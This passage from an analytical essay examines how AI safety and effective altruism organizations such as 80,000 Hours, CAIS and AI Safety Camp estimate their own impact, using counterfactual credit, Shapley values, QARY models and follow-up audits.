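Benjamin Todd replied to Savoie that such cases were fairly uncommon. He said that 80,000 Hours rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a plan change and most often treated its help as a speed-up of six months to four years. He said it also sometimes subtracted other groups' costs. He thought this made it hard for the credit to add up to more than 100% in practice.

In an early count by 80,000 Hours, donors attributed 28% of their expected gifts to its influence, which fits a typical figure of 30%. But the smallest reductions in its 2018 review were 20% or less, which left it claiming at least 80% of the credit. If such cases were common among the few changes that made up most of the total, a typical figure of 30% would be a poor guide to the total.

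The 30% is a discount for what people would have given anyway, not a share of joint work. In another discussion, about giving pledges, an 80,000 Hours staff member explained that the organization used a figure of about 30% from Giving What We Can's survey of pledgers. A critic pointed out that nobody had chosen the figure to prevent double counting, and that it can't do so reliably, because four organizations that each claim 30% of the credit for the same career claim 120% between them.

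To test Todd's claim, someone would need a sample of people whom several organizations had helped, and the share of the credit that each organization claimed for each person, recorded before it saw the others' figures. The difficult part is matching people across organizations that keep their records private. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, mentions that Kairos is building a database, Talent Commons, where programmes can share information about participants who consent. If several programmes also entered the credit they claim, someone could run this test.

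### Three cases with numbers

Some of the people who shared Savoie's concern suggested using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that always divides exactly 100% of the credit. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, credits each with whatever the result gains when it joins, and averages this over every possible order:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

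Here v is the value a given set of contributors would produce. For a single career, v is 1 if those contributors would have been enough to bring the person into the field and 0 otherwise.

Suppose A is a research group with money for one post, and B and C are fellowships, either of which could have supplied a suitable person. The post produces nothing unless A and at least one of the fellowships contribute.

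| Order of joining | Whose arrival completes the set |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the set in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. Counterfactual credit counts only what would be lost if one contributor were missing and the others remained, so A gets 1 and B and C get 0.

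| Situation | Counterfactual credit | Sum | Shapley values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C are all necessary | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| Either A or B is enough | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| A is necessary, with either B or C | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1 |

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends dividing credit by Shapley value rather than by counterfactual impact, though he admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". He gives the example of calculus, which either Newton or Leibniz would have invented without the other, so neither gets any counterfactual credit for it. He also applies Shapley values to hiring, where another applicant could have filled the post. An employer with one post and n equally good applicants gets n/(n + 1) of the credit, and the applicants share the rest. (Sempere gives the employer 85.7% when there are seven applicants,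 but that is the figure for six. The correct figure is 87.5%, which leaves each applicant less than 2%.) A fellowship that sends people into crowded applicant pools therefore earns little credit under either method.

The middle row of the table shows that shared work can also be undercounted. If either of two fellowships alone would have brought the student into the field, both should report zero, and a donor who believed both reports might conclude that both could close without loss. Zero is too low even for one fellowship, because a student who attends it leaves a place at the other for somebody else, and whatever that person gains is part of the first fellowship's counterfactual impact.

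An 80,000 Hours staff member described a case in which asking people what they would have done otherwise misses most of the effect. Three people have a 10%, an 80% and a 90% chance of taking a giving pledge. A workshop by 80,000 Hours raises each chance by ten points, so the third person pledges. Then a talk by Giving What We Can raises the other two people's chances by ten points, so the second person pledges. The third person truthfully says she would have pledged anyway after the talk, so 80,000 Hours records nothing. The second person was already 90% likely to pledge before the talk, so Giving What We Can records a tenth of a pledge. The expected number of pledges has risen by 0.5, from 1.8 to 2.3, but the two organizations have recorded only 0.1 between them.

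A critic pointed out that the result depends on the effects in the example being small. If a local group had raised someone's chance of pledging to 30% and she then pledged on the spot at a workshop, the workshop's organizers would probably count most of that pledge, and the group might count much of it too. Whether a field's reports add up to too much or too little therefore depends on how its programmes work together. AI safety fellowships, which are selective and often come late in a series of programmes, could err in either direction, and their reports alone aren't enough to tell which.

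### Picking the rule to suit the case

Counterfactual credit suits an organization deciding whether to keep helping a certain kind of person, since it should care about everything that would be lost if it stopped. Shapley values are better for checking whether a whole field's claims are consistent, or for dividing a reward. Because each rule has its uses, an organization that reports on itself can give a respectable reason for whichever one it prefers, and nothing prevents it from using a different rule for each alumnus.

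Suppose a fellowship has helped 300 people, 100 in each of the three situations, and that in the last one it is always B rather than A.

| Situation | Counterfactual credit | Shapley value | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| It and two others were all necessary | 100 | 33.3 | 100 |
| It or one other was enough | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| It was one of two interchangeable partners | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 166.7 |

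The two rules happen to give the same total here. By choosing the higher figure in each row, the fellowship raises its total by two-thirds, and it can defend every entry separately. Staff could do this unintentionally, because "she told us she couldn't have done it without us" and "we played a part in this" are both natural things to write about an alumna. Few people writing case studies would notice that they had switched rules between pages.

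Giving What We Can's staff estimated that in 2023 and 2024 the organization raised $6 for highly effective charities for every dollar it spent. An appendix to *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) explains the rule for counting donations. If a donor would have given nothing without Giving What We Can, and nothing without the charity evaluator GiveWell, Giving What We Can counts the whole donation. If only GiveWell influenced the donor, it counts nothing, even if the donor has signed Giving What We Can's pledge. Whitfield reasons that the organization's incentive to work with the first donor should reflect the full value of the gift. He adds that some people would rather divide the credit so that the shares add up to 100%.

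The rule favors Giving What We Can when several organizations were necessary for a donation, but the report states the rule, so readers can adjust for it. If two other organizations were necessary for the same donations and each spent as much as Giving What We Can, the three together raised $2 per dollar spent. If there were six such organizations in total, they would only have broken even.

Whitfield divides the credit for one kind of overlap. Giving What We Can values a pledge to give 10% of one's income at about $15,000 in extra donations. Partner organizations persuade some people to sign, and Giving What We Can then helps them keep donating, so both might count the full amount. The report recommends crediting $10,000 to whoever obtained the pledge and $5,000 to Giving What We Can for the later support. Whitfield calls these figures subjective and says they are meant to set the right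 incentives. Giving What We Can has a stake in the split it chose, but it published its reasoning and admitted that the overlap with GiveWell remains. An AI safety fellowship could write an equally useful appendix in an afternoon.

### What Shapley values leave open

Shapley values are less neutral than they can seem. They always add up to the total, but someone has to decide who counts as a contributor. If the reading group, the adviser and the fellowship were all necessary, each gets a third. Including the student, who was surely necessary too, reduces each share to a quarter, and including her employer and the employer's main donor reduces it to a sixth. Sempere points out that if 100 parties are necessary to save a life, the cost per life by Shapley value is 100 times the counterfactual cost, so a field that lists contributors thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't.

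How the list groups contributors matters as much as its length. In another of Sempere's examples, a government vaccinates people and a small charity sends reminders. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary agencies. Similarly, a fellowship could raise its share of the credit for a student's career from a third to three-fifths by listing its teaching, mentoring and office space as three separate contributors alongside the reading group and the adviser.

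The calculation also needs more information than anyone has. Three contributors form eight possible combinations, counting the empty one, and six form 64. Someone must judge what would have happened if only the contributors in each combination had been present, and participants already do badly at imagining the absence of a single programme.

A more basic objection is that donors can't tell from a share of past credit what another dollar would do. One commenter offered a choice between two uses of $5,000. The first would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9% certain to pay for it anyway, and any extra money would achieve nothing. The second would save one life and has no other donor. A simple Shapley calculation credits the first gift with 1.5 lives, half of the three, so it appears better than the second, but its expected effect is only 0.003 lives. When the critic from Founders Pledge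 and his colleagues asked policy groups what share of the credit they deserved for a new policy, the groups gave answers such as "40%", which he couldn't interpret. He got more useful answers by asking when the change would have happened without them.

Defenders of the rule reply that a careful user would treat the other donor's decision as fixed, which leaves one contributor and an ordinary counterfactual. That defense works, but it requires the donor to do the counterfactual analysis first. A better reply is that funders respond to one another year after year, so few of their decisions are fixed. This matters in AI safety, where a handful of funders supply most of the money and each can leave a project for another to fund. Even so, a donor would do better to find out what the other funders plan than to calculate shares.

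### What a donor should ask

Suppose that a donor values the student's new career at $150,000 (an invented figure), and that the reading group, the adviser and the fellowship were all necessary for it.

| Organization | Spent on her | Value claimed | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading group | $5,000 | $150,000 | 30 times |
| Adviser | $15,000 | $150,000 | 10 times |
| Fellowship | $80,000 | $150,000 | 1.9 times |
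| All three together | $100,000 | $150,000 | 1.5 times |

A donor who sees only the reading group's report should first ask which rule the group used to assign credit and whether it used the same rule for every person. "We count the full value whenever someone says they needed us" is an acceptable answer. If nobody in the group can answer, the total has no definite meaning.

Donors should ask who else helped. Organizations can ask alumni to name every programme and adviser that mattered to them, as Coefficient Giving's team did, and publish how many named each one without identifying any alumni. If a fellowship reports 50 placements and adds that 20 of those people had also been through another programme, readers have most of what they need to know about overlap.

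Finally, the donor should ask what the other organizations spent, and whether they would have to spend more. If the adviser has time for more calls and the fellowship has empty places, another $5,000 for the reading group might really return 30 times its cost. If the fellowship is full, the next student from the reading group will take a place from another applicant unless someone pays $80,000 for an extra place. A funder that supports all three organizations doesn't need to divide the credit. It can add up its grants and count each person once.

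## Estimates that research nonprofits make of their own work

Fellowships and career advisers count people, whom an outsider can at least look up. A research nonprofit mostly produces papers and tests, and has to argue that these made AI safer. The most detailed numbers from such a nonprofit come from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which does research and also runs programmes to draw other researchers into AI safety, known as field-building. In 2023 it published models of how much safety research several field-building programmes, including its own, would add. CAIS commissioned the models to help it choose between programmes, and its staff helped set the inputs, so the results for its own programmes are in effect a self-assessment. It said it did not necessarily endorse every number.

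### The quality-adjusted research year

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers three programmes for people already working in machine learning. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize contest about trojans, hidden faults planted in an AI model to make it misbehave when triggered. The other two were a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

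CAIS measured the benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work (2,000 hours) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community who works now, at peak productivity, and stays in the AI profession. The research topic is assumed to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). Work that differs in any of these respects counts for more or less than one QARY.

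QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral adds up 60 years of a career. CAIS subtracted the total without the programme from the total with it, then divided the difference by the cost in millions of dollars.

Its simplest example is a programme that spends $100,000 on 100 researchers, each of whom would otherwise spend 60 years on irrelevant topics. The programme gives each researcher a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead, which adds 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs per researcher. The total is 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

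In the actual calculations, a professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or current PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist. CAIS assumed that everyone in the three professional programmes had average ability. It rated work on trojans as 10 times as relevant as work on adversarial robustness, and valued research done a year from now at 20% less than research done today. This discount, lower productivity early in a career and the chance of leaving AI together reduce the results by a factor of about 14, so a 60-year career counts as slightly more than four years.

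The formula has no term for replacement, which probably matters most in CAIS's models of student programmes.

### Who supplied the inputs

CAIS took its inputs from its own staff and from people with experience of the programmes. It said most assumptions were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted to make them consistent and reconcile disagreements.

To estimate the change in relevance, the practitioners guessed which topics participants worked on before and after each programme, and CAIS decided how relevant each topic was. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, CAIS assumed that scientists, professors and PhD students already spent half their time on trojans (rated 10) and half on topics rated 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It then assumed that the contest raised this average to 5.15 for the rest of their careers. That increase corresponds to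 moving about 1% of their research to trojans, though the text gives 2%.

CAIS called this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". It recommended that future assessments compare participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. It also said that switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a result more than a thousandfold.

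The ratings create a conflict of interest because CAIS chooses the topics of its prizes and also decides how much those topics are worth. It modelled a hypothetical prize on power aversion, a topic it rated 100, with $15,000 less in awards than the Trojan Detection Challenge. It estimated that this prize would produce 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 390 for the real contest. CAIS may be right about the topic, but a donor who disagrees should not accept either figure.

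### Where the 74-fold spread comes from

CAIS showed the results after each group of inputs, so readers can see which groups account for the differences between the programmes. All figures are in QARYs per $1 million.

| Inputs included so far | Challenge | Workshop | Social | Social ÷ Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 1,800 | 3,100 | 34,000 | 19 |
| Plus type of researcher | 690 | 6,500 | 77,000 | 112 |
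| Plus relevance of their research | 5,500 | 47,000 | 394,000 | 72 |
| Plus productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 390 | 3,300 | 29,000 | 74 |

CAIS estimated that the social was 112 times as cost-effective as the contest, even before accounting for how either one changed anyone's research. The social cost about $15 per participant, compared with $200 for the workshop and $300 for the contest. Many of its participants were professors, while the contest had a much larger share of engineers.

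A contestant who spends weeks on trojans presumably learns more about them than someone who briefly attends a party, so the relevance step could have closed much of the gap. It did not, because CAIS believed that the programmes had similar lasting effects. A reader asked how CAIS had estimated these effects and was told that they differed only about twofold between programmes, while cost per participant differed about 20-fold and seniority about sevenfold. He answered that a difference of only twofold was far from obvious, and that he still didn't know why the practitioners believed their numbers. This objection seems right. If a party and a contest change people's research by about the same amount, the party will be more cost-effective because it costs less per participant.

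CAIS counted anyone who stayed at the social for more than about five minutes as an attendee. Another reader ran the code and was surprised to find about 310 attendees, each credited with roughly half a QARY. By his reading, the social raised the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257. Across 310 people, that increase is equivalent to only one or two moving permanently from an irrelevant topic to trojans. But nobody had followed up with the attendees to check whether any had moved.

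The benefit is proportional to the change in relevance, so redoing the social's result with a smaller change takes one line of arithmetic.

| Assumption about the social | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| As published | 29,000 |
| Every attendee counts as one scientist, including professors | about 13,000 |
| The change in relevance was a tenth as large | 2,900 |
| Both | about 1,300 |

If the social had a tenth of the assumed effect, it would fall slightly below the workshop. That smaller effect would mean about a one-in-six chance that a single attendee switched permanently to research on trojans, and no evidence shows that this is less likely than the published assumption.

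Even the lowest figure is well above the 170 QARYs per $1 million CAIS calculated for paying a leading scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for a year. But CAIS assumed that the scientist would drop the topic when the money ran out, while it assumed that a conversation at the social would affect someone's research for decades. If the scientist also kept working on trojans after the grant ended, the grant would produce roughly 860 QARYs per $1 million, more than twice the figure for the Trojan Detection Challenge. The finding that all three programmes beat direct funding suits CAIS, which runs such programmes, and it depends partly on how long CAIS assumed each effect would last.

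### Low scores for student programmes

CAIS gave one of its own programmes a relatively low estimate. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses the same method to estimate 19 QARYs per $1 million for MLSS, CAIS's summer course for undergraduates, about half the figure for funding a PhD student directly (35). However, CAIS had already replaced the course with one it expected to be better, so the low estimate supported an earlier decision.

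The Atlas Fellowship, another organization's programme for high school students, scored lowest, at 4.7. CAIS asked the fellowship's organizers for input, but they were too busy. CAIS then leaned towards optimism where it was very unsure, and noted that QARYs leave out benefits other than technical safety research. These were fair precautions, but an organization that scores both itself and others usually knows much more about its own programmes, and readers can't tell how much that affected the ranking.

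### What Apollo Research, Rethink Priorities and Forethought claim

Other research nonprofits often describe their impact in words rather than numbers. Their claims are easier to judge when sorted into claims about outputs (what the organization made, such as papers), uptake (whether somebody used those outputs) and counterfactual impact (what would not have happened without the organization).

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) begins with tests of OpenAI's o1 model before its public release. Apollo's paper on the results is an output, and OpenAI's cooperation is uptake. Apollo also lists coverage in *TIME*, *The Times* and other outlets, but press attention doesn't show that anybody made a different decision. *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), the web page introducing the report, said the organization still had room for funding.

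In November 2026 Apollo Research described a much closer collaboration with OpenAI, a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months working across the company's training, evaluations and internal deployment. This is strong evidence of uptake, because a company is unlikely to give outsiders that much access if it considers their work useless. It is weaker evidence of counterfactual impact, since OpenAI might have run similar tests itself or invited another group. OpenAI knows more than anyone about what it would have done, but it has a stake in the answer because it looks more responsible if people believe outside tests changed its plans.

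Rethink Priorities, which does research for funders and other organizations, said in its fundraising post for 2026 that it reports mainly outputs and their immediate effects because it works through other organizations and its ultimate impact is complex to measure. It was developing a system to track later effects and planned to present results in 2026. Donors learn less from such a report than from a model like CAIS's, but they are also less likely to mistake a guess for a measurement.

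Rethink Priorities' *2025 results* makes some counterfactual claims. It says that unrestricted donations pay for work that "might not otherwise receive dedicated funding", and gives three examples of influential work that began this way, including the organization's early research on digital consciousness. The examples show how the work was first funded, but not whether another funder would have paid for it. Rethink Priorities also says it "accelerated" work on AI risk by giving administrative and strategic support to nine young projects, including Apollo, but it doesn't say how much time this saved. This makes it at least the third organization, after MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund, with a claim to some of the credit for Apollo.

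Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) predicts what new funding would achieve. Forethought, which studies how the world could manage the transition to very advanced AI, asked for $2.4 million to maintain its baseline budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. It said that extra researchers would "significantly accelerate" its research, and that fellowships and events would make sure its ideas led to real changes in AI development. It also cited endorsements from Longview and Coefficient Giving, which were recommending it to other donors. Both probably know far more about Forethought than a small donor could find out, but an endorsement gives their conclusion without their reasoning, and recommending a grantee gives them a stake in its success.

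| Claim | Kind | Evidence that it would not have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo published a paper on its tests of o1 | Output | Other groups confirm that they had no similar tests planned |
| Apollo's evaluators worked inside OpenAI | Uptake | A decision that OpenAI changed because of what they found |
| Rethink Priorities accelerated nine projects | Counterfactual | The launch dates each project expected without its help |
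| Its unrestricted work might have gone unfunded | Counterfactual | Rejections from other funders |
| Money would accelerate Forethought's research | Counterfactual | Its research plans under each budget, written in advance |

Organizations could supply some of this evidence with little effort. Rethink Priorities presumably knows which funders turned down its projects, and Forethought could publish its two research plans before it learns which budget it will have.

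Donors can more easily check what their money buys than what the research achieves. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 to hire up to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, among other things. A donor can find out a year later whether those people started work, but it is much harder to find out whether they reduced any risk.

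### Why research is harder to check than placement

A research nonprofit has a few large projects and nothing similar to compare them with, so an evaluator has to judge what other researchers would have found without its work, and when. A fellowship, by contrast, can compare its alumni with applicants it narrowly rejected.

Several groups often work on the same problem, and the first to publish usually gets the credit, even if it was only months ahead. If a group publishes a method that stays useful for five years, and a rival would have published an equivalent six months later, the group made the method available six months sooner, which is 10% of its useful life. The group should also get some credit for freeing the rival to work on something else, but it may well claim credit for the whole method in its report.

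Such races often leave little evidence that they happened. When two groups publish the same idea in the same month, everyone can see that neither was essential. But when one group publishes first, its rival may abandon the project and leave a half-finished draft that no outsider sees, so the published work looks unique. An evaluator can ask likely rivals what they were working on, but those rivals have their own reasons to say they had nearly finished.

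There is no agreed measure of how much risk a paper removes, even if everyone agrees on what the paper changed. CAIS estimated its impact in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) because estimating risk reduction would have required strong assumptions about how research leads to safety. A year that produces a breakthrough can therefore count for the same number of QARYs as a year that produces nothing. QARYs also exclude work by politicians and lobbyists, so an organization that mainly influences policy would score close to zero.

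The few people who can judge the research well are mostly colleagues, competitors, grantees or funders of the organization that did it. CAIS relied on practitioners for many of the inputs to its estimates but did not name them, so readers can't tell which of them had worked with CAIS or received money from it. Some evidence also has to stay private, which can protect the public but leave donors unable to check the most important results. Apollo Research tests unreleased models, so it needs norms on conflicts of interest and on managing sensitive information, which it published in November 2025.

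Later use of the research can provide better evidence. If an AI company keeps paying to run a nonprofit's test, or one of the nonprofit's competitors builds on its method, someone with no stake in the nonprofit's reputation has found the work useful. Such use still doesn't show whether someone else would have produced the work without the nonprofit.

### The case for publishing a rough model

CAIS presented its models as a starting point for discussion and invited people who disagreed to propose their own. It argued that explicit models make it easier to see what a disagreement is about. For example, under its 20% annual discount, a research year today is worth six research years eight years from now. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable with each year of delay would value a research year today at only 0.23 of a research year eight years from now. Two donors who agree about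 the students in a programme could therefore disagree 26-fold about its value because of this one input.

CAIS also made its work unusually easy to check. It published the code, and its *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models* defines the inputs and gives their values. Readers can therefore find errors that they couldn't find in a report that says only that the organization has been influential. For example, the reader who ran the code noticed that one calculation for the social divided a total by 400 attendees, although the model produced about 312 on average. If he understood the calculation correctly, using the same number in both places would raise the social's result by about 28%.

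One reader searched the published code for the assumption that directly funded scientists have ten times the average ability, but every ability setting he could find was equal to one. The reader who had asked about the lasting effects said that such a model might help an organization turn its own intuitions into decisions, but wasn't obviously useful to anyone else.

People can also compare estimates without noticing that their assumptions differ. Another commenter estimated that a new safety researcher cost $30,000, assumed ten time-discounted years of work from each, and got 333 QARYs per $1 million. The commenter thought this was close to CAIS's result for MLSS, but that result was 19. Under CAIS's discounting, an average scientist working on adversarial robustness would produce only about four QARYs in a career, so the two estimates were hardly in the same unit.

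These are reasons to label a rough model better, and they apply more strongly to an organization that doesn't disclose its assumptions. A reader of the student analysis asked CAIS to say, for each main result, which inputs came from its own views and which from evidence such as feedback surveys. That would take little extra work, and sceptics would know which inputs to challenge first.

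## What outside checks found

In 2019, Ajeya Cotra contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in 80,000 Hours' review of 2018 and asked them more detailed questions about what they would have done without its help. Some described a much smaller role for 80,000 Hours than the review had claimed. Based on their answers, Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its tracked impact by a factor of two.

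Cotra's follow-up is probably the most direct test so far of a self-assessment in or near AI safety, because she went back to the same people. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for it as her employer and also funded 80,000 Hours. The result is public because 80,000 Hours included it in its list of mistakes and called its credulity about career changes the most important mistake it discovered that year. The account doesn't include the number of people Cotra contacted or the questions she asked them, so the factor of two is one person's estimate with no margin of error.

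The interviewer's questions may have mattered more than her independence. In the glossary of the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours defined a significant plan change as one made by someone "who told us they shifted their career plans" because of its help. Someone could sincerely credit a call with 80,000 Hours even if a friend had talked them into applying for the same job a week earlier. An interviewer would learn about the friend by asking what else the person was reading, whom they had spoken to and where they had already applied.

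80,000 Hours then reviewed its earlier claims and decided it had been too optimistic about how easily it could change the long-term direction of people's careers. This was especially true for people who already had ties to effective altruism, since the movement also helps people change careers in other ways. Five plan changes that staff had rated 100 or more did not meet the new standard.

The five failures and the factor of two are different measurements, and the first doesn't obviously explain the second. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded 20 changes rated 100 and one rated 1,000, or 3,000 points in all. If the five came from this group and were all rated 100, removing them would cut the total by 500 points, or 17%. If one of them was the change rated 1,000, the cut would be 1,400 points, or 47%. So unless the change rated 1,000 was among the failures, most of a twofold reduction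 would have to come from giving 80,000 Hours less credit for changes that still counted as top ones. 80,000 Hours was unsure how far to lower its estimates, though it thought its new standard was similar to Cotra's.

An error at the top of the scale could affect strategy as well as fundraising. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* reported that the organization's yearly total had doubled, from roughly 1,200 points to 2,400, once it started using the ratings of 100 and 1,000. Eleven changes had received those ratings. Without the two new categories, growth was 31%. According to *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*, the organization decided during 2018 to concentrate on producing more changes rated 100. Its interviews had examined cases of this kind too gently.

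In the 2020 review, Todd lowered his estimate of plan changes per full-time employee by 20% for 2018 and 2019, but raised it for 2016 and 2017. He also became more confident that 80,000 Hours was useful to the most promising newcomers. These were again the organization's own judgements, made after it had tightened its methods, and they suggest that the stricter methods did not simply lower every estimate.

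One year, 80,000 Hours also had a third party conduct the interviews for its top plan changes, so that people would feel less pressure to please it. Its own staff conducted most of the interviews behind its case studies. An outside interviewer makes it easier for people to say that an organization made little difference, but staff still decide whom to interview and how much weight to give the answers.

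### Why the best cases shrink

A second look at the highest-rated cases would probably have lowered their ratings even if staff had rated everyone without bias. Suppose 20 career changes are each worth 50 points, and staff are equally likely to rate each one 20 points too high or too low. If ten get 70 points and ten get 30, the total is 1,000, which is correct. An outsider who accurately rechecks the top ten will find 500 points where the organization claimed 700. If the organization then corrects only those ten, its total will fall to 800, which is 20% too low.

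Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The cases at the top of any noisy ranking include some that really are the best and some that got there by a lucky error, and a fresh look removes the luck. In the simplest model,

expected true value = average + k × (rating − average)

where k is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences, and the rest is error. If the average rating is 10 points and k is 0.5, a change rated 100 is worth 55 points on average. Raters with no bias at all would then have overstated such changes by a factor of 1.8, close to Cotra's estimate. Nobody knows k for 80,000 Hours, and career impact is too lopsided for such a simple formula to be accurate, but staff whose scale went up in steps of ten could easily have made errors that large.

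Unbiased mistakes can also inflate the total when the lower category is much larger than the higher one. 80,000 Hours had recorded 133 changes rated 10 and 20 rated 100. Suppose these were the true numbers and staff put 5% of each group in the other category by mistake. About seven changes that should be rated 10 would be rated 100, and one that should be rated 100 would be rated 10. Staff would then record 26 changes rated 100, of which seven (27%) did not belong there. That is close to the share that failed the new standard, if all five failures came from the 21 top changes. A 5% error rate could therefore explain the five failures without any bias in the organization's favour.

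Luck, self-interest and poor questions would all make top cases fall on a second look. They differ in what else they predict.

| Cause | A random sample of all cases, rechecked | What would remove the error |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky errors at the top | Stays about the same on average, if the errors are balanced | A second, separate rating of every case |
| Raters who want a high total | Falls | Raters with no stake |
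| Questions that miss other influences | Falls | Better questions, whoever asks them |

Cotra followed up top changes rather than a random sample, so her result can't rule out luck. But 80,000 Hours' own diagnosis points to poor questions. The errors were concentrated among people who had ties to effective altruism, as you would expect from a questionnaire that ignores other influences but not from luck alone. The organization's staff also found the five failures themselves once they had a stricter standard, so at least part of the error could be corrected without an outsider.

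There is less evidence that staff inflated their ratings out of self-interest, and in one case they erred the other way by becoming too strict about what deserved a 10. But a stake in the result can also affect which questions people think to ask. People have little reason to redesign an interview that keeps producing favorable results, and 80,000 Hours used its old method for years before a funder's analyst tried a more demanding one.

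Cotra's follow-up changed both the questions and the person asking them, so we can't tell how much each change mattered. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, also had a stake in the result. Her low estimate made its earlier grants to 80,000 Hours look less wise, which makes the estimate easier to believe. But a funder deciding how much to give next may prefer to be too sceptical rather than too generous. The people she asked may also have wanted to impress a large funder, for example by appearing self-directed if they hoped for a grant one day. The true figure could lie between hers and the original.

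### One new researcher for $12,000 to $30,000

When Arb Research assessed AI Safety Camp in 2024, the camp had no detailed estimate of its own impact to correct, so Arb had to produce one. The camp's organizers commissioned and paid for the work, and the published disclosure mentions no right to stop publication.

The evaluators, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, from about a tenth of the people who had ever taken part. They also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had answered the survey, and compared their publications before and after attending.

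Of the 101 people, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that grew out of it. The evaluators then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have published such work without the camp. That left eight people, or 7.9%, who "plausibly changed their career trajectory" after the camp. From this the evaluators estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5% to 10% of participants in a similar camp would become researchers who otherwise would not have joined the field.

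To estimate the cost per researcher, the evaluators assumed about 100 participants a year and used the organizers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. The headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 pairs the low budget with the 5% rate and the high budget with the 10% rate. The other two pairings give $6,000 and $60,000, which the evaluators called optimistic and pessimistic. The headline range makes sense if a better-funded camp converts more people, but the data don't test that assumption.

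The same arithmetic gives very different answers for the other rates in the assessment.

| Evidence | Share who became researchers because of the camp | Cost each, $60,000 budget | Cost each, $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, if nobody who stayed silent needed the camp (4 of 249) | 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| Looked up, no earlier research experience (8 of 101) | 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
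| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal (4 of 24) | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Everyone looked up who began publishing (21 of 101) | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,000 |

The evaluators had good reason to prefer the second row. The first counts people who didn't reply as failures, the third relies on those keen enough to reply, and the fourth credits the camp with every later publication. But the 7.9% represents only eight people, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%, wider than the published range on both sides.

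The rate and the cost also come from different camps. The evaluators measured the rate at three online camps held some years earlier and took the cost from proposed budgets for future camps. They chose the earlier camps partly because enough time had passed for careers to develop, which is sensible, but it means the rate and the cost describe different versions of the programme. In a later passage, they compared training a new researcher with funding an existing one and put the cost of training at about $40,000, above their headline range. They did not explain the difference, but $40,000 is still half the $80,000 they estimated for funding an existing researcher for a year.

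Holton and Yagudin listed most of the serious weaknesses themselves. The first was that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so someone who starts publishing afterwards may not have needed it. They had no comparison group to check this. If half of the eight would have entered the field anyway, the rate falls to 4% and every cost in the second row doubles. They also could not judge the quality of anyone's research, so they counted anyone with at least one publication as a researcher. Their estimate did not account for replacement, although they noted that new researchers add little if the field is short of money rather than people.

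They also assumed that the camp did no harm to participants or to the field. Most self-assessments make the same assumption without stating it, and an estimate that counts only benefits leaves out any harm. The assumption isn't always safe. 80,000 Hours has disclosed that an adviser, in a call before 2019, was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person being advised published work that they later regretted, because they feared it might contribute to the development of dangerous technologies.

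Some of the evaluators' choices were unfavourable to the camp. Their filter for research experience may have excluded people who switched to safety because of the camp, and they assumed that established researchers gained nothing from it. When they compared the camp with grants that paid people to retrain in AI safety, at an average of $53,000 a year, they generously assumed that every grant turned someone into a safety researcher who would not otherwise have become one. Even so, the camp's cost looked similar or lower. They warned that the comparison was rough because the programmes reach people at different stages.

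Holton, who led the work, wrote that he had expected virtually every participant to have already been on the way into AI safety, but found several clear cases of people who had not been. According to the organizers, he had no connection with the camp. Because he expected the opposite, his favourable finding deserves more weight than the same finding from an alumnus would.

### Could paid evaluators have said no?

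Some camp alumni were involved in the assessment. Yagudin had taken part in early camps, and the evaluators chose Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research, as a typical example of the survey respondents who had called the camp pivotal. They disclosed who he was. The assessment counts four such respondents in one place and five in another, so a director of the firm doing the evaluation supplied at least a fifth of the survey's strongest evidence. Without him, the share would fall from four of 24 to three of 23, or 13%. The preferred figure of 7.9% came from the publication search, so his reply hardly affects the main result, but leaving it out would have done no harm.

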